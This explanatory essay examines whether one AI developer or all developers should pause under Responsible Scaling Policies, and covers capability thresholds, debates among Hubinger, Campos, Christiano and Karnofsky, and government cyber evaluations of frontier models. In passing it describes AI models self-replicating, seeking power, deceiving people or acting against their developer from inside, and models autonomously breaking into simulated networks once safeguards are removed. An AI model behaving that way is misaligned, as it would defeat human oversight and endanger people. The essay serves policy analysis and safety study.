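# Who should stop when one AI developer crosses a danger threshold: company-level and coordinated pauses under Responsible Scaling Policies

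## What must a company stop under a Responsible Scaling Policy?

A Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a public document in which an AI company states how dangerous its models may become before it must strengthen its safeguards, and what it will stop doing if those safeguards are not ready. Safeguards are anything that reduces the danger, such as security against theft of the model, filters against misuse, monitoring, and evidence that the model behaves as its developers intend. Most companies with such a policy are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Many use another name for the document, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. AISafety.info, an introductory website, treats such documents as versions of the same thing.

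The usual definition of a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a post by METR, a research group then named ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An RSP specifies the level of capability that a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until the protections improve. A good policy, in METR's account, specifies which test results would show that continuing is unsafe, which protections the company needs, how it will test, how it will respond to a bad result, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments. METR hoped that people who fear AI and people who think those fears are premature could both accept such a policy, since it restricts development and deployment only if dangerous capabilities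 appear. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and called them a first step that companies could take before regulation.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published the first company policy with METR's advice a week earlier. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more later made the same promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies in December 2025.

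### From a test result to a pause

Under an RSP, a company promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, it will not go further until it has certain safeguards. The company tests the model, compares the result with a capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability), checks whether the matching safeguards are in place, and then continues or pauses. Anthropic (2023) worked out each step in some detail in version 1.0 of its policy.

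Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. It placed its own models of the time at ASL-2, meaning that they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no significant risk of catastrophe. It defined catastrophe as harm directly caused by a model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing such a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of copying itself and operating without human help.

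For the second of these, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each taking a competent human roughly two to eight hours. One was to build a simple computer worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Testers were to look for underlying ability even if the finished product might refuse to use it, because a thief could remove the refusals with a little extra training. A model therefore counted as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% of its training budget would bring out the ability.

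The tests were due every three months and each time "effective compute" had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic also designed the tests to give an early warning, with a safety buffer of about six times. Suppose a model triggers the warning at an effective compute of 1 and becomes dangerous at 6. A model tested just below 1 can grow to just under 4 before the next test, which still leaves some room while the testers work. This margin depends on the buffer really being sixfold, which nobody could measure with much confidence in 2023.

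When a test suggested that a model was close to the next level, Anthropic would activate that level's security measures and go on training if it already had them. If it did not, it would pause training and investigate. If the test turned out to have been too cautious, Anthropic would write better tests, amend the policy and resume. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them. Anthropic would also stop offering a model to new customers, and check existing uses for emergencies, if a model already on the market turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown.

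A pause of this kind has no fixed length and ends when the safeguards are ready. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, made this central to his case for RSPs in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who calls for a pause must have some condition for ending it in mind, and should write that condition into a policy. The condition may be one that nobody knows how to meet. METR wrote that an RSP might commit a company to an indefinite pause if an AI could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so bring that danger on quickly.

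### Five things a company can hold

"Pause" can refer to at least five activities, and much of the disagreement about pauses is easier to follow once they are apart.

Public release is the most familiar activity a company might have to stop. Withholding a model from customers removes the danger that they will misuse it. Anthropic's 2023 policy barred the release of an ASL-3 model until expert testers had tried hard, and failed, to get seriously dangerous help out of it. In limited cases, a small group of vetted users could have access.

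Use inside the company is easier to overlook. Employees can misuse a model, intruders can misuse an employee's account, and a model working on the company's own systems can do damage with no customer involved. METR gives the example of a model that could help make biological weapons. According to METR, if the developer cannot stop users from getting that help, it must refrain from deploying the model, "including internally". Anthropic's policy likewise applied its deployment safeguards to anything an ASL-3 model produced, inside or outside the company. Some internal use has to continue, if only for testing, and Anthropic promised to monitor and log it.

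A company may also have to stop training the model further. Merely possessing the model is dangerous in this case, because someone may steal it or it may escape during internal use, and filters on the product prevent neither. Anthropic called these containment risks, and they were why its policy could require it to stop training as well as release.

The next large training run also needs its own rule, because a company might finish one model, lock it away and start on a bigger one. In METR's weapons example, a developer whose security is too weak must avoid building further models with the same dangerous ability until its security improves. Anthropic promised to have ASL-3 security before training any ASL-3 model. Neither rule forbids a new model that stays below the threshold.

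The broadest pause would cover all capability research, including work on algorithms and data and the small experiments that inform the next large training run. Anthropic's 2023 policy is ambiguous about whether it required this. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" when its safeguards fell behind, and a footnote defined scaling to include algorithmic improvements. But the response procedure covered only training, weights and deployment, and no step required researchers to stop working on methods. The narrower reading, under which this research could continue, seems better. If it is right, a company could develop new techniques during a pause and use them to make up much of the lost ground quickly afterward. The company would then lose less by pausing, but the pause would also gain less time.

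The policy let much of the company's work continue during a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had. Anthropic's short summary, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, describes the training pause as temporary and says the company could use its strongest models from the level below to develop the missing safeguards. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to stop.

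Other companies' policies differed on whether deployment, development or both had to stop. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in 2025, nine contained conditions for halting deployment, eight contained conditions for halting development, and only six contained both. Amazon promised not to deploy a model whose risks it could not mitigate, but METR found no similar promise about training. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, committed to restricting deployment if a model's protection against misuse was weak and to pausing its further development if security was weak. OpenAI required safeguards before release for a model at its "High" level, and during development too for one at "Critical". It was to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it had specified those safeguards.

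### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its own staff ran the tests and judged whether a warning result was real, though outside experts helped design the tests. The chief executive and the head of information security were to be among those who decided what to do with a model that had overshot a threshold. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer reported each quarter to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic had to consult before the board changed the policy. The policy mentioned external audits only in a sketch of what ASL-4 might require. At OpenAI, according to METR, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

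A company that pauses until it believes things are safe still faces the same competitive pressure not to pause, and to lift any pause early. A defender of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments pointed out this weakness in a reply to Hubinger, and argued that developers should have to demonstrate safety to outside bodies before proceeding.

Even a company with the best intentions may be unable to tell whether its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported, after more than two years under its policy, that capability levels fixed in advance had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It put the stronger safeguards in place as a precaution. That was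 reasonable for its own models, but Anthropic conceded that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies to act. A company said to have crossed a threshold often only thinks it may have, based on evidence that its rivals have not seen.

### What "in compliance" means

A company that crosses a threshold, finds its safeguards inadequate and stops is complying with its policy. Apart from procedural lapses such as a missed test, it breaks the policy only if it continues without the required safeguards. This distinction may also matter legally, because California's Senate Bill 53, in the passages that METR reproduced, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

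Rivals may be in compliance for different reasons. A rival's model may be less capable and not yet at the threshold, so its policy requires nothing yet. The rival's continued work poses less of the danger in question during the lag, which is the time it needs to reach the leader's present capability.

Or the rival may be just as capable and have its safeguards ready. An RSP is supposed to allow and even reward this. Anthropic moved up a level without pausing when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

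If the rival has a weaker policy, or none, it can continue with a model as dangerous as the one its competitor has shelved without breaking any promise. Policies differ in which dangers they cover. In December 2025 METR listed AI self-improvement among OpenAI's risk categories, whereas Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The ability to automate AI research would therefore have counted towards a threshold at OpenAI but would not, on its own, have counted at Meta. Policies also differ in how they measure danger. xAI accepted a model for release if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, while most of the other policies relied on descriptions of what a model could help someone do.

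A policy may even allow a company to keep scaling when the company itself considers this unsafe. METR had worried from the start that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could. It suggested that a company might keep scaling despite the danger if other developers' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself a narrower exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise it refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company gave up this position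 when it rewrote the policy that year.

A rival that is "in compliance", then, may be behind, may be safe, or may have promised very little. Suppose one company crosses a threshold without the required safeguards and must stop, but its rivals' policies let them continue. What should the rivals do? The company can stop by itself, which is a company-level pause (many writers call it "unilateral"). Several developers can stop together, by agreement, under a shared rule or on a government's order, which is a coordinated pause. Or the company can make its own stop depend on whether the others stop too, which is a conditional pause.

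## Why would only the company that crosses the threshold stop?

One answer is that the rivals should carry on until they reach the same threshold, and then stop as well. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who defended RSPs as "pauses done right", gave this answer on 13 October 2023 in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was responding to a post from the previous day, *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (Colbourn, 2023), which argued for a global and indefinite stop to frontier AI development until nearly all experts agreed on a safe way forward or the world's public voted to resume. Colbourn considered RSPs deeply flawed because he thought the danger was already plain enough to justify stopping.

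Hubinger, who posts as "evhub", put the chance of doom at around 80%, but he thought a global stop was "basically unworkable" and preferred RSPs that governments would enforce.

Akash Wasil asked what would happen under such a regime when a test revealed a dangerous capability, and whether the government could order a national pause. Hubinger replied that presumably "the pause would just be for that company's scaling", and that other organizations still in compliance would be fine. So he had in mind a pause that a government imposes on one company under a rule covering everyone. Such a pause is much easier to defend than a voluntary stop by one company whose rivals have promised nothing.

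Wasil accepted that for some dangers, such as strong hacking abilities, the company that built the system should stop and the others could keep going. He was less sure about an AI that could develop better AI systems, or one that showed signs it might take over, such as copying itself, seeking power or deceiving people. He asked whether stopping the first company would be enough if three to ten others were within a few months of the same capability, or whether they would all need to pause together.

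Hubinger answered that the leader has to stop and try to show, for example, that it understands its model well enough to keep scaling. If it cannot, the others catch up and they are "all blocked on the same spot", which should not be dangerous if the thresholds are in the right places. If it can, it continues ahead of the others until the next threshold, where it has to provide even stronger evidence. He made no exception for takeover or AI research, although a lag of a few months may matter more for some dangers than for others.

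### The longer case

Early on 14 October Hubinger published *RSPs are pauses done right* and linked to it in the thread. The post describes how he hoped the system would develop. Companies would first adopt policies voluntarily. While models were weak, the policies would rely mainly on tests of what the models could do. They would openly leave the requirements for stronger models unspecified, because nobody yet knew what evidence could show that a model capable of takeover was safe. Governments would then turn the policies into law, and researchers would supply the missing requirements by developing tests of how well a developer understands its own model.

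A company that reached this level would have to pass such a test before scaling further. Hubinger expected this block to push companies to move resources from scaling to interpretability, which is research into what goes on inside a trained model. Companies would therefore have a reason to do the safety work, and the first to finish it would move ahead.

Hubinger also thought that a rule binding only later models would be politically easier to pass, because companies and governments would more readily give up possible future gains than gains they already had.

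Another advantage is that the rule needs very little coordination once it exists. Each company assesses its own model and safeguards, so it does not have to negotiate with competitors, agree on a common starting date or find out how far along they are.

### Three companies and one threshold

Suppose three companies normally advance at the same speed. Company A reaches a threshold in month 0, company B in month 3 and company C in month 6. Each starts work on its safeguards only when it reaches the threshold, and makes no other progress until they are ready.

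| Case | A waits | B waits | C waits | Position in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards take 4 months | Months 0–4 | Months 3–7 | Months 6–10 | A leads B by 3 months and C by 6 |
| Safeguards take 12 months | Months 0–12 | Months 3–15 | Months 6–18 | All three are level, and A is about to resume |
| Safeguards take 12 months, but C has no such threshold | Months 0–12 | Months 3–15 | Never | C leads by 6 months |

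In the first case, B has caught up by the time A resumes. But B still has to finish its own safeguards and cannot move until month 7, so A regains its three-month lead. A would lose that lead if B had started work on its safeguards in month 0, when it heard that A had stopped, or if A published a method that B could copy immediately. Both would be good for safety, but they would increase the disadvantage of stopping first.

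Hubinger had the second case in mind when he spoke of everyone being blocked. From month 6 to month 12, all three companies are paused, though they have negotiated nothing. The best model in the world stops improving earlier, in month 0, because B and C spend the months before they reach the threshold building things that A already has.

In the third case, C passes the threshold in month 6 without slowing down. A loses its lead over a rival like this if its pause lasts longer than that lead. If A's safeguards had taken only four months, its lead over C would have shrunk from six months to two.

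The argument works in the first two cases but fails in the third. Whether the real world resembles the first two depends on several assumptions, most of which critics disputed within weeks.

### Would everyone stop at the same point?

The companies need the same standard for resuming as well as the same threshold for stopping. Suppose A takes twelve months to convince itself that its model is safe, while B accepts an argument that takes one month to write. B stops at the same threshold in month 3, resumes in month 4 and is eight months ahead when A starts again, even though both companies have followed their policies.

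Hubinger thought the exact choice of test mattered little. He expected most dangerous capabilities to rise together, so measuring any of them should be enough, and he noted that researchers could check whether they were rising together. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RSPs are pauses done right* doubted that the capabilities would keep doing so. The commenter argued that companies wanting to pass a test would try to suppress the particular ability it measured, which would make that ability a worse indicator of the others.

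Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards and had studied safety rules in the nuclear industry, thought the thresholds themselves were too vague. He complained in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, written on 25 October as simeon_c (2023), that RSPs named worrying abilities without saying how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic's policy, for instance, called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the lower figure. METR's sample threshold for biological weapons was the point at which a model would help most people with a life sciences degree do the work of a specialist. Campos asked whether a model that could help only a tenth of them would be acceptable.

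Campos wanted companies to start from a stated level of risk, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity, and then show that they were below it, as nuclear operators do. Nobody in 2023 could estimate such a number for an AI model with much confidence. Campos took this as a reason for more caution, since in risk management "we don't know" counts as a failure. His criticism is a serious problem for the idea that rivals will stop at the same point, because two companies can adopt the same wording, interpret "unlikely" differently and stop at very different levels of danger.

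Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different objection in 2023, arguing that Anthropic's policy did not really specify when Anthropic would stop. The policy listed security measures that the company had to adopt before going further, but it could adopt them whenever it chose, whatever its models were like. He could not imagine Anthropic wanting to continue and being unable to. In terms of the example, he expected the safeguards to take no time, so nobody would ever be blocked.

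Hubinger replied that a security requirement is still a condition, and that failing to meet it could by itself cause a pause. He conceded that Anthropic had not yet specified the other conditions, though it had promised to do so before going beyond ASL-3. At the time, a prediction market estimated a 35% chance that Anthropic would have to pause for at least a month because of its security commitments.

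Hubinger was right about the wording of the policy. But his answer to Wasil relied on the leading developer showing that it understood its model, and the only company policy at the time did not yet require this. Habryka's objection therefore applied to the part of the argument that mattered most for loss of control.

### Would the tests work, and would it be safe to wait at the threshold?

A company stops only if its tests show that it has crossed the threshold. If company A tests thoroughly and company B tests carelessly, A stops while B passes the same point without noticing, which puts the more honest company at a disadvantage. Hubinger wanted policies to guard against this by committing companies to provide evidence that they were testing properly, for example by using an external auditor.

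He was fairly confident that testers could reliably find out whether a model had a dangerous ability if they gave it extra training to bring the ability out and did the engineering carefully. David Krueger, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed in a reply to *RSPs are pauses done right* that November. Krueger pointed out that people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, such as having them reason step by step. A model connected to tools and other software may also do things that no test of the model alone would predict. A developer's testers would have to match what everyone else in the world could come up with.

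Hubinger conceded that he had probably put his claim too strongly, but he still thought the problem was manageable. Gains from such techniques seemed small compared with gains from scaling, and testers could look directly for abilities that would make the techniques more powerful, such as a model correcting its own errors. Most importantly, a company could keep its strongest model in-house or share it only with a few partners whose software it could examine. Restricting access in this way helps against misuse by customers, but much less if the danger is that the model will act against its developer from inside the company.

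The tests that could end the pause were less developed. Hubinger said that nobody yet knew how to test reliably whether a model would try to do something dangerous, as opposed to whether it could. If its model was capable of takeover, A therefore had no known way to meet the conditions for continuing. The pause might last twelve months or many years, and the longer it lasted, the more companies would reach the threshold and the more tempting it would become to accept weak evidence.

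Several companies would then hold models at the threshold, each with its own staff and security weaknesses. This is acceptable only if the threshold lies well below the point of danger. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, who helped develop and promote RSPs, estimated a well over 90% chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe.

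Campos was much less comfortable. He had asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year, and their estimates were several times above 1%, with some as high as 5%. This was an informal poll of people around him, and he didn't explain how they reached their figures. Even so, the estimates conflict sharply with the idea that companies would be waiting at a safe threshold.

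Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a more concrete reason to worry. If someone steals a model and its weights spread widely, others can keep improving it with new training methods and tools long after its developer judged it safe. A model that is harmless at the threshold today may therefore cross it next year, even if its developer does nothing. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, concluded that training models even slightly larger than the best of that time noticeably increased the risk.

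A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* pointed out that RSPs assume a substantial period in which models are capable enough to trigger the tests but not yet capable enough to threaten humanity. If this period is long, the first company to stop can wait while the others catch up, but if it is very short, a company might pass through it between tests.

### Who makes the last company stop?

When Hubinger wrote his post, only Anthropic had published an RSP, so every other developer was in the position of Company C in the third case. Wasil told Hubinger that voluntary policies were clearly not enough, because some companies would never write one and competition would make it hard for those that did to pause for more than a few months.

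Hubinger did not dispute this. He said he wanted the government to have the power to make companies stop, and that voluntary policies were one of the best ways to get there. *RSPs are pauses done right* argues that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of the companies have committed to a safety standard and the other 20% are charging ahead recklessly, because governments can impose the existing standard on the rest.

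Christiano and Karnofsky took much the same position that month. Christiano wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, because companies were unlikely to adopt them universally or submit to adequate oversight. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He hoped very good RSPs could reduce the risk perhaps tenfold, but that would still leave a great deal of risk. He understood why people might object to calling a private company "responsible" if it caused a 1% risk of extinction. He supported RSPs because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make it less likely.

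Karnofsky went further and said that, if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately, backed by regulation and with limits on large training runs, new hardware and new algorithms. But he did not expect enough people to agree and, like METR, saw RSPs as a compromise that people less worried about AI could also accept. He thought regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly end up stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In reply, Colbourn asked how far this had influenced his preference for RSPs over an immediate pause.

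Karnofsky also thought partial coverage could make matters worse. If one country regulated and others did not, researchers might move. If the rules were full of loopholes, compliance would be effectively voluntary, and the people most worried about AI would drop out while the least worried raced ahead. Christiano similarly worried that pausing large training runs only in the West might drive development to places with laxer rules. Neither concluded that coverage had to be complete from the start. Karnofsky thought, with very low confidence, that a well-supported American moratorium would probably be good even before other countries joined, because it would show them how seriously the United States took the danger.

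Campos disagreed about where voluntary policies would lead. He expected companies to lobby for a weak version that promised safety without slowing progress, and he doubted that policymakers could tell it from a strong one. Governments would then have little time to correct the mistake before the risks rose. He was also alarmed by METR's suggested exception for a company with dangerous rivals, which he called the "white knight clause", because every company thinks of itself as one of the good ones. He suggested that companies instead promise to follow adequate safety measures if all other large developers did too, with reliable enforcement and government approval under antitrust law.

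Hubinger replied on 26 October that he found the post frustrating. He agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but thought the question was whether passing them into law would make better laws easier or harder to get later. He believed it would make them easier to get, because AI's growing economic impact would keep giving governments new chances to act.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This is a better result than the harshest critics of 2023 predicted. But California's requirement falls short of the rule that Hubinger's argument needs, because each developer must publish and comply with its own framework, and A's threshold may be far from C's.

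By the start of 2025, a LessWrong reviewer of *RSPs are pauses done right* had concluded that the post should have put far more weight on regulation. The reviewer thought a company with a voluntary RSP was unlikely to pause by itself for as long as it took to reach a broadly reasonable level of safety. The reviewer also didn't see a likely path to 80% of companies having reasonable policies if powerful AI came soon. On this view, voluntary RSPs are not pauses done right, but RSPs under international regulation might be.

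People close to Anthropic later disagreed about whether the company had ever meant to stop alone. Karnofsky said in an interview, later quoted in an online comment, that a promise to pause whatever others did "was never the intent". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by someone who had pushed for Anthropic's new policy, acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression of such a promise and that Anthropic was responsible. One reader replied in a comment that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Habryka, quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thought the old policy had been "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic was trying to do. He thought it was right both to abandon the policy and to hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

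## Is one company's pause enough for cyber and biological capabilities?

A company-level pause makes most sense when the danger is misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon has to get it from a particular model, and the company that trained that model controls access to it. The company can withhold the model, release it with filters that block dangerous requests, or offer it only to people it has vetted. It can also guard the weights against theft. If these measures work, the model adds nothing to what attackers can do, whatever other companies are doing. This is why Wasil, in his exchange with Hubinger, could accept that a pause by one company might be enough for strong hacking abilities.

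An attacker will use the best model they can reach without being blocked. Suppose company A's model scores 10 on some scale of usefulness to attackers, B's scores 8 and C's scores 6, and none has working safeguards. If A withholds its model, the best score available to attackers drops from 10 to 8. If C withholds its model while A and B carry on, the best available score stays at 10. Withholding A's model stops helping once B's model reaches 10, unless B has working safeguards by then.

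One company's pause protects people only until someone else offers the same ability without safeguards. Stopping B and C as well would lengthen that interval but not make A's model safer. How much this matters depends on how long the interval is and what people can do in that time.

### How long does the interval last for cyber?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, measures their cyber capabilities partly with a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

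The first model to finish was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* recounts that Anthropic had suggested Mythos was too dangerous for public release. Anthropic instead worked with other companies through Project Glasswing, an alliance for cybersecurity testing.

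Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was short. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that by May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulated network that no model had finished before.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders watching for intruders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

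Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos still offered protection after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, because OpenAI also kept its weights private and could filter and monitor customers' use. That protection becomes much weaker once a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because anyone can then download it, remove its refusals and run it on their own machine. The developer cannot monitor those users, ban them or recall the copies.

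In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the delay. AISI gave two leading open-weight models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on its simulated networks. It then looked for the earlier closed models that had performed about as well. Barry later made a similar comparison for the research organization Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of cyber ability.

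| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |

AISI summarized its results as a delay of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considered the network results weaker evidence because it had only a few networks. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true delay may be slightly shorter. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated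 $46 with GLM-5.2.

The delay could change. AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would match the unusually large jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber work.

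A few months can still make a considerable difference in ability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the best open ones. But because progress is so fast, a company can't solve the problem by holding back one model. By the time open models catch up, the company will probably have a stronger model and face the same decision.

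### What can defenders do with those months?

Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws in software. If a defender finds a flaw first, the software's maintainers can release a fix, and everyone who installs it is safe from that flaw, even if the attacker later gets a much better model. So a few months of restricted access can produce protection that lasts after the restriction ends.

A company that locks its model away completely wastes this opportunity, because maintainers cannot use the model and open-weight models keep improving in the meantime. For cyber, giving defenders a head start therefore seems better than giving nobody access, provided the company chooses the defenders carefully and keeps the weights secure.

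The head start is less useful if organizations are slow to install fixes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations that December to fix flaws within hours rather than days, cut unnecessary connections to the internet and keep tested backups. The agency also told them to replace internet-facing systems they could not scan, fix or monitor, and to assume until then that intruders might already be inside. Few organizations can do all of this in half a year. The NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

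The effects of an open model catching up with Mythos are still hard to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, judged that GLM-5.3 had reached that level less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Early in the autumn, he saw little public evidence of new harm and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". By the end of that month, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, still largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

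Lambert's evidence fits two explanations. Mythos may never have been as dangerous as people feared, in which case withholding it achieved little. Or defenders may have used the interval well, and an open release in April would have done much more damage. The October disclosures don't settle which is right. Each one allows people to repair a flaw, but so many at once suggests that plenty of flaws remained when the open model arrived. Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one stage of a successful attack, which is a reason not to treat a model's test score as a forecast of harm.

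### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tried something between a full stop and an ordinary release with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things:

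- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest. It strengthened protection of the model's weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored what Astra did during training and testing.

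On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also found two unknown flaws during an automated test, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release but now judged its safeguards strong enough to go ahead.

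OpenAI began the release two days later. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that a limited set of organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak program received the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days. Daybreak lets organizations use OpenAI's models for cybersecurity research, according to SiliconANGLE. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for the most advanced security work, though OpenAI planned to give more defenders this access later. Everyone else would get a model that refused such requests.

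For misuse, this arrangement has clear advantages over a full stop. Defenders can start repairing software, ordinary customers can use the model for everything else, and OpenAI gives up much less to its competitors. Companies are more likely to accept a restriction that does less harm to their business. The arrangement also requires nothing from rivals whose models are less capable.

Its weakness is that it depends on the filters. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI had added separate filters and account monitoring to catch such cases, and it treated suspicious accounts more strictly. It admitted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including the work of defenders. OpenAI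 itself decided that these safeguards were sufficient.

AISI later showed how much the safeguards were blocking. It built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run took about 43 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with about 15 hours and $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

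AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows roughly what someone with a copy without them could do. The result probably overstates the danger to a well-run company, because nobody was defending the network and AISI had disabled one of the usual Windows protections. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

The NCSC expected open models with similar abilities to appear during 2027. If they appear four to seven months after Astra's release, that would be between January and April of that year. OpenAI's restrictions can help defenders make use of the time before then, but they cannot delay the open models.

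Other companies' policies may not require even this much. GovAI noticed that Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations when it rewrote its policy in 2026, perhaps because Anthropic thought such operations were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model like Astra could therefore reach the highest cyber level at OpenAI without crossing any cyber threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic still restricted Mythos, which shows that a company may hold back a model even when its policy names no cyber threshold, but nobody can count on a rival to do so.

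### Why the same delay is worth less for biology

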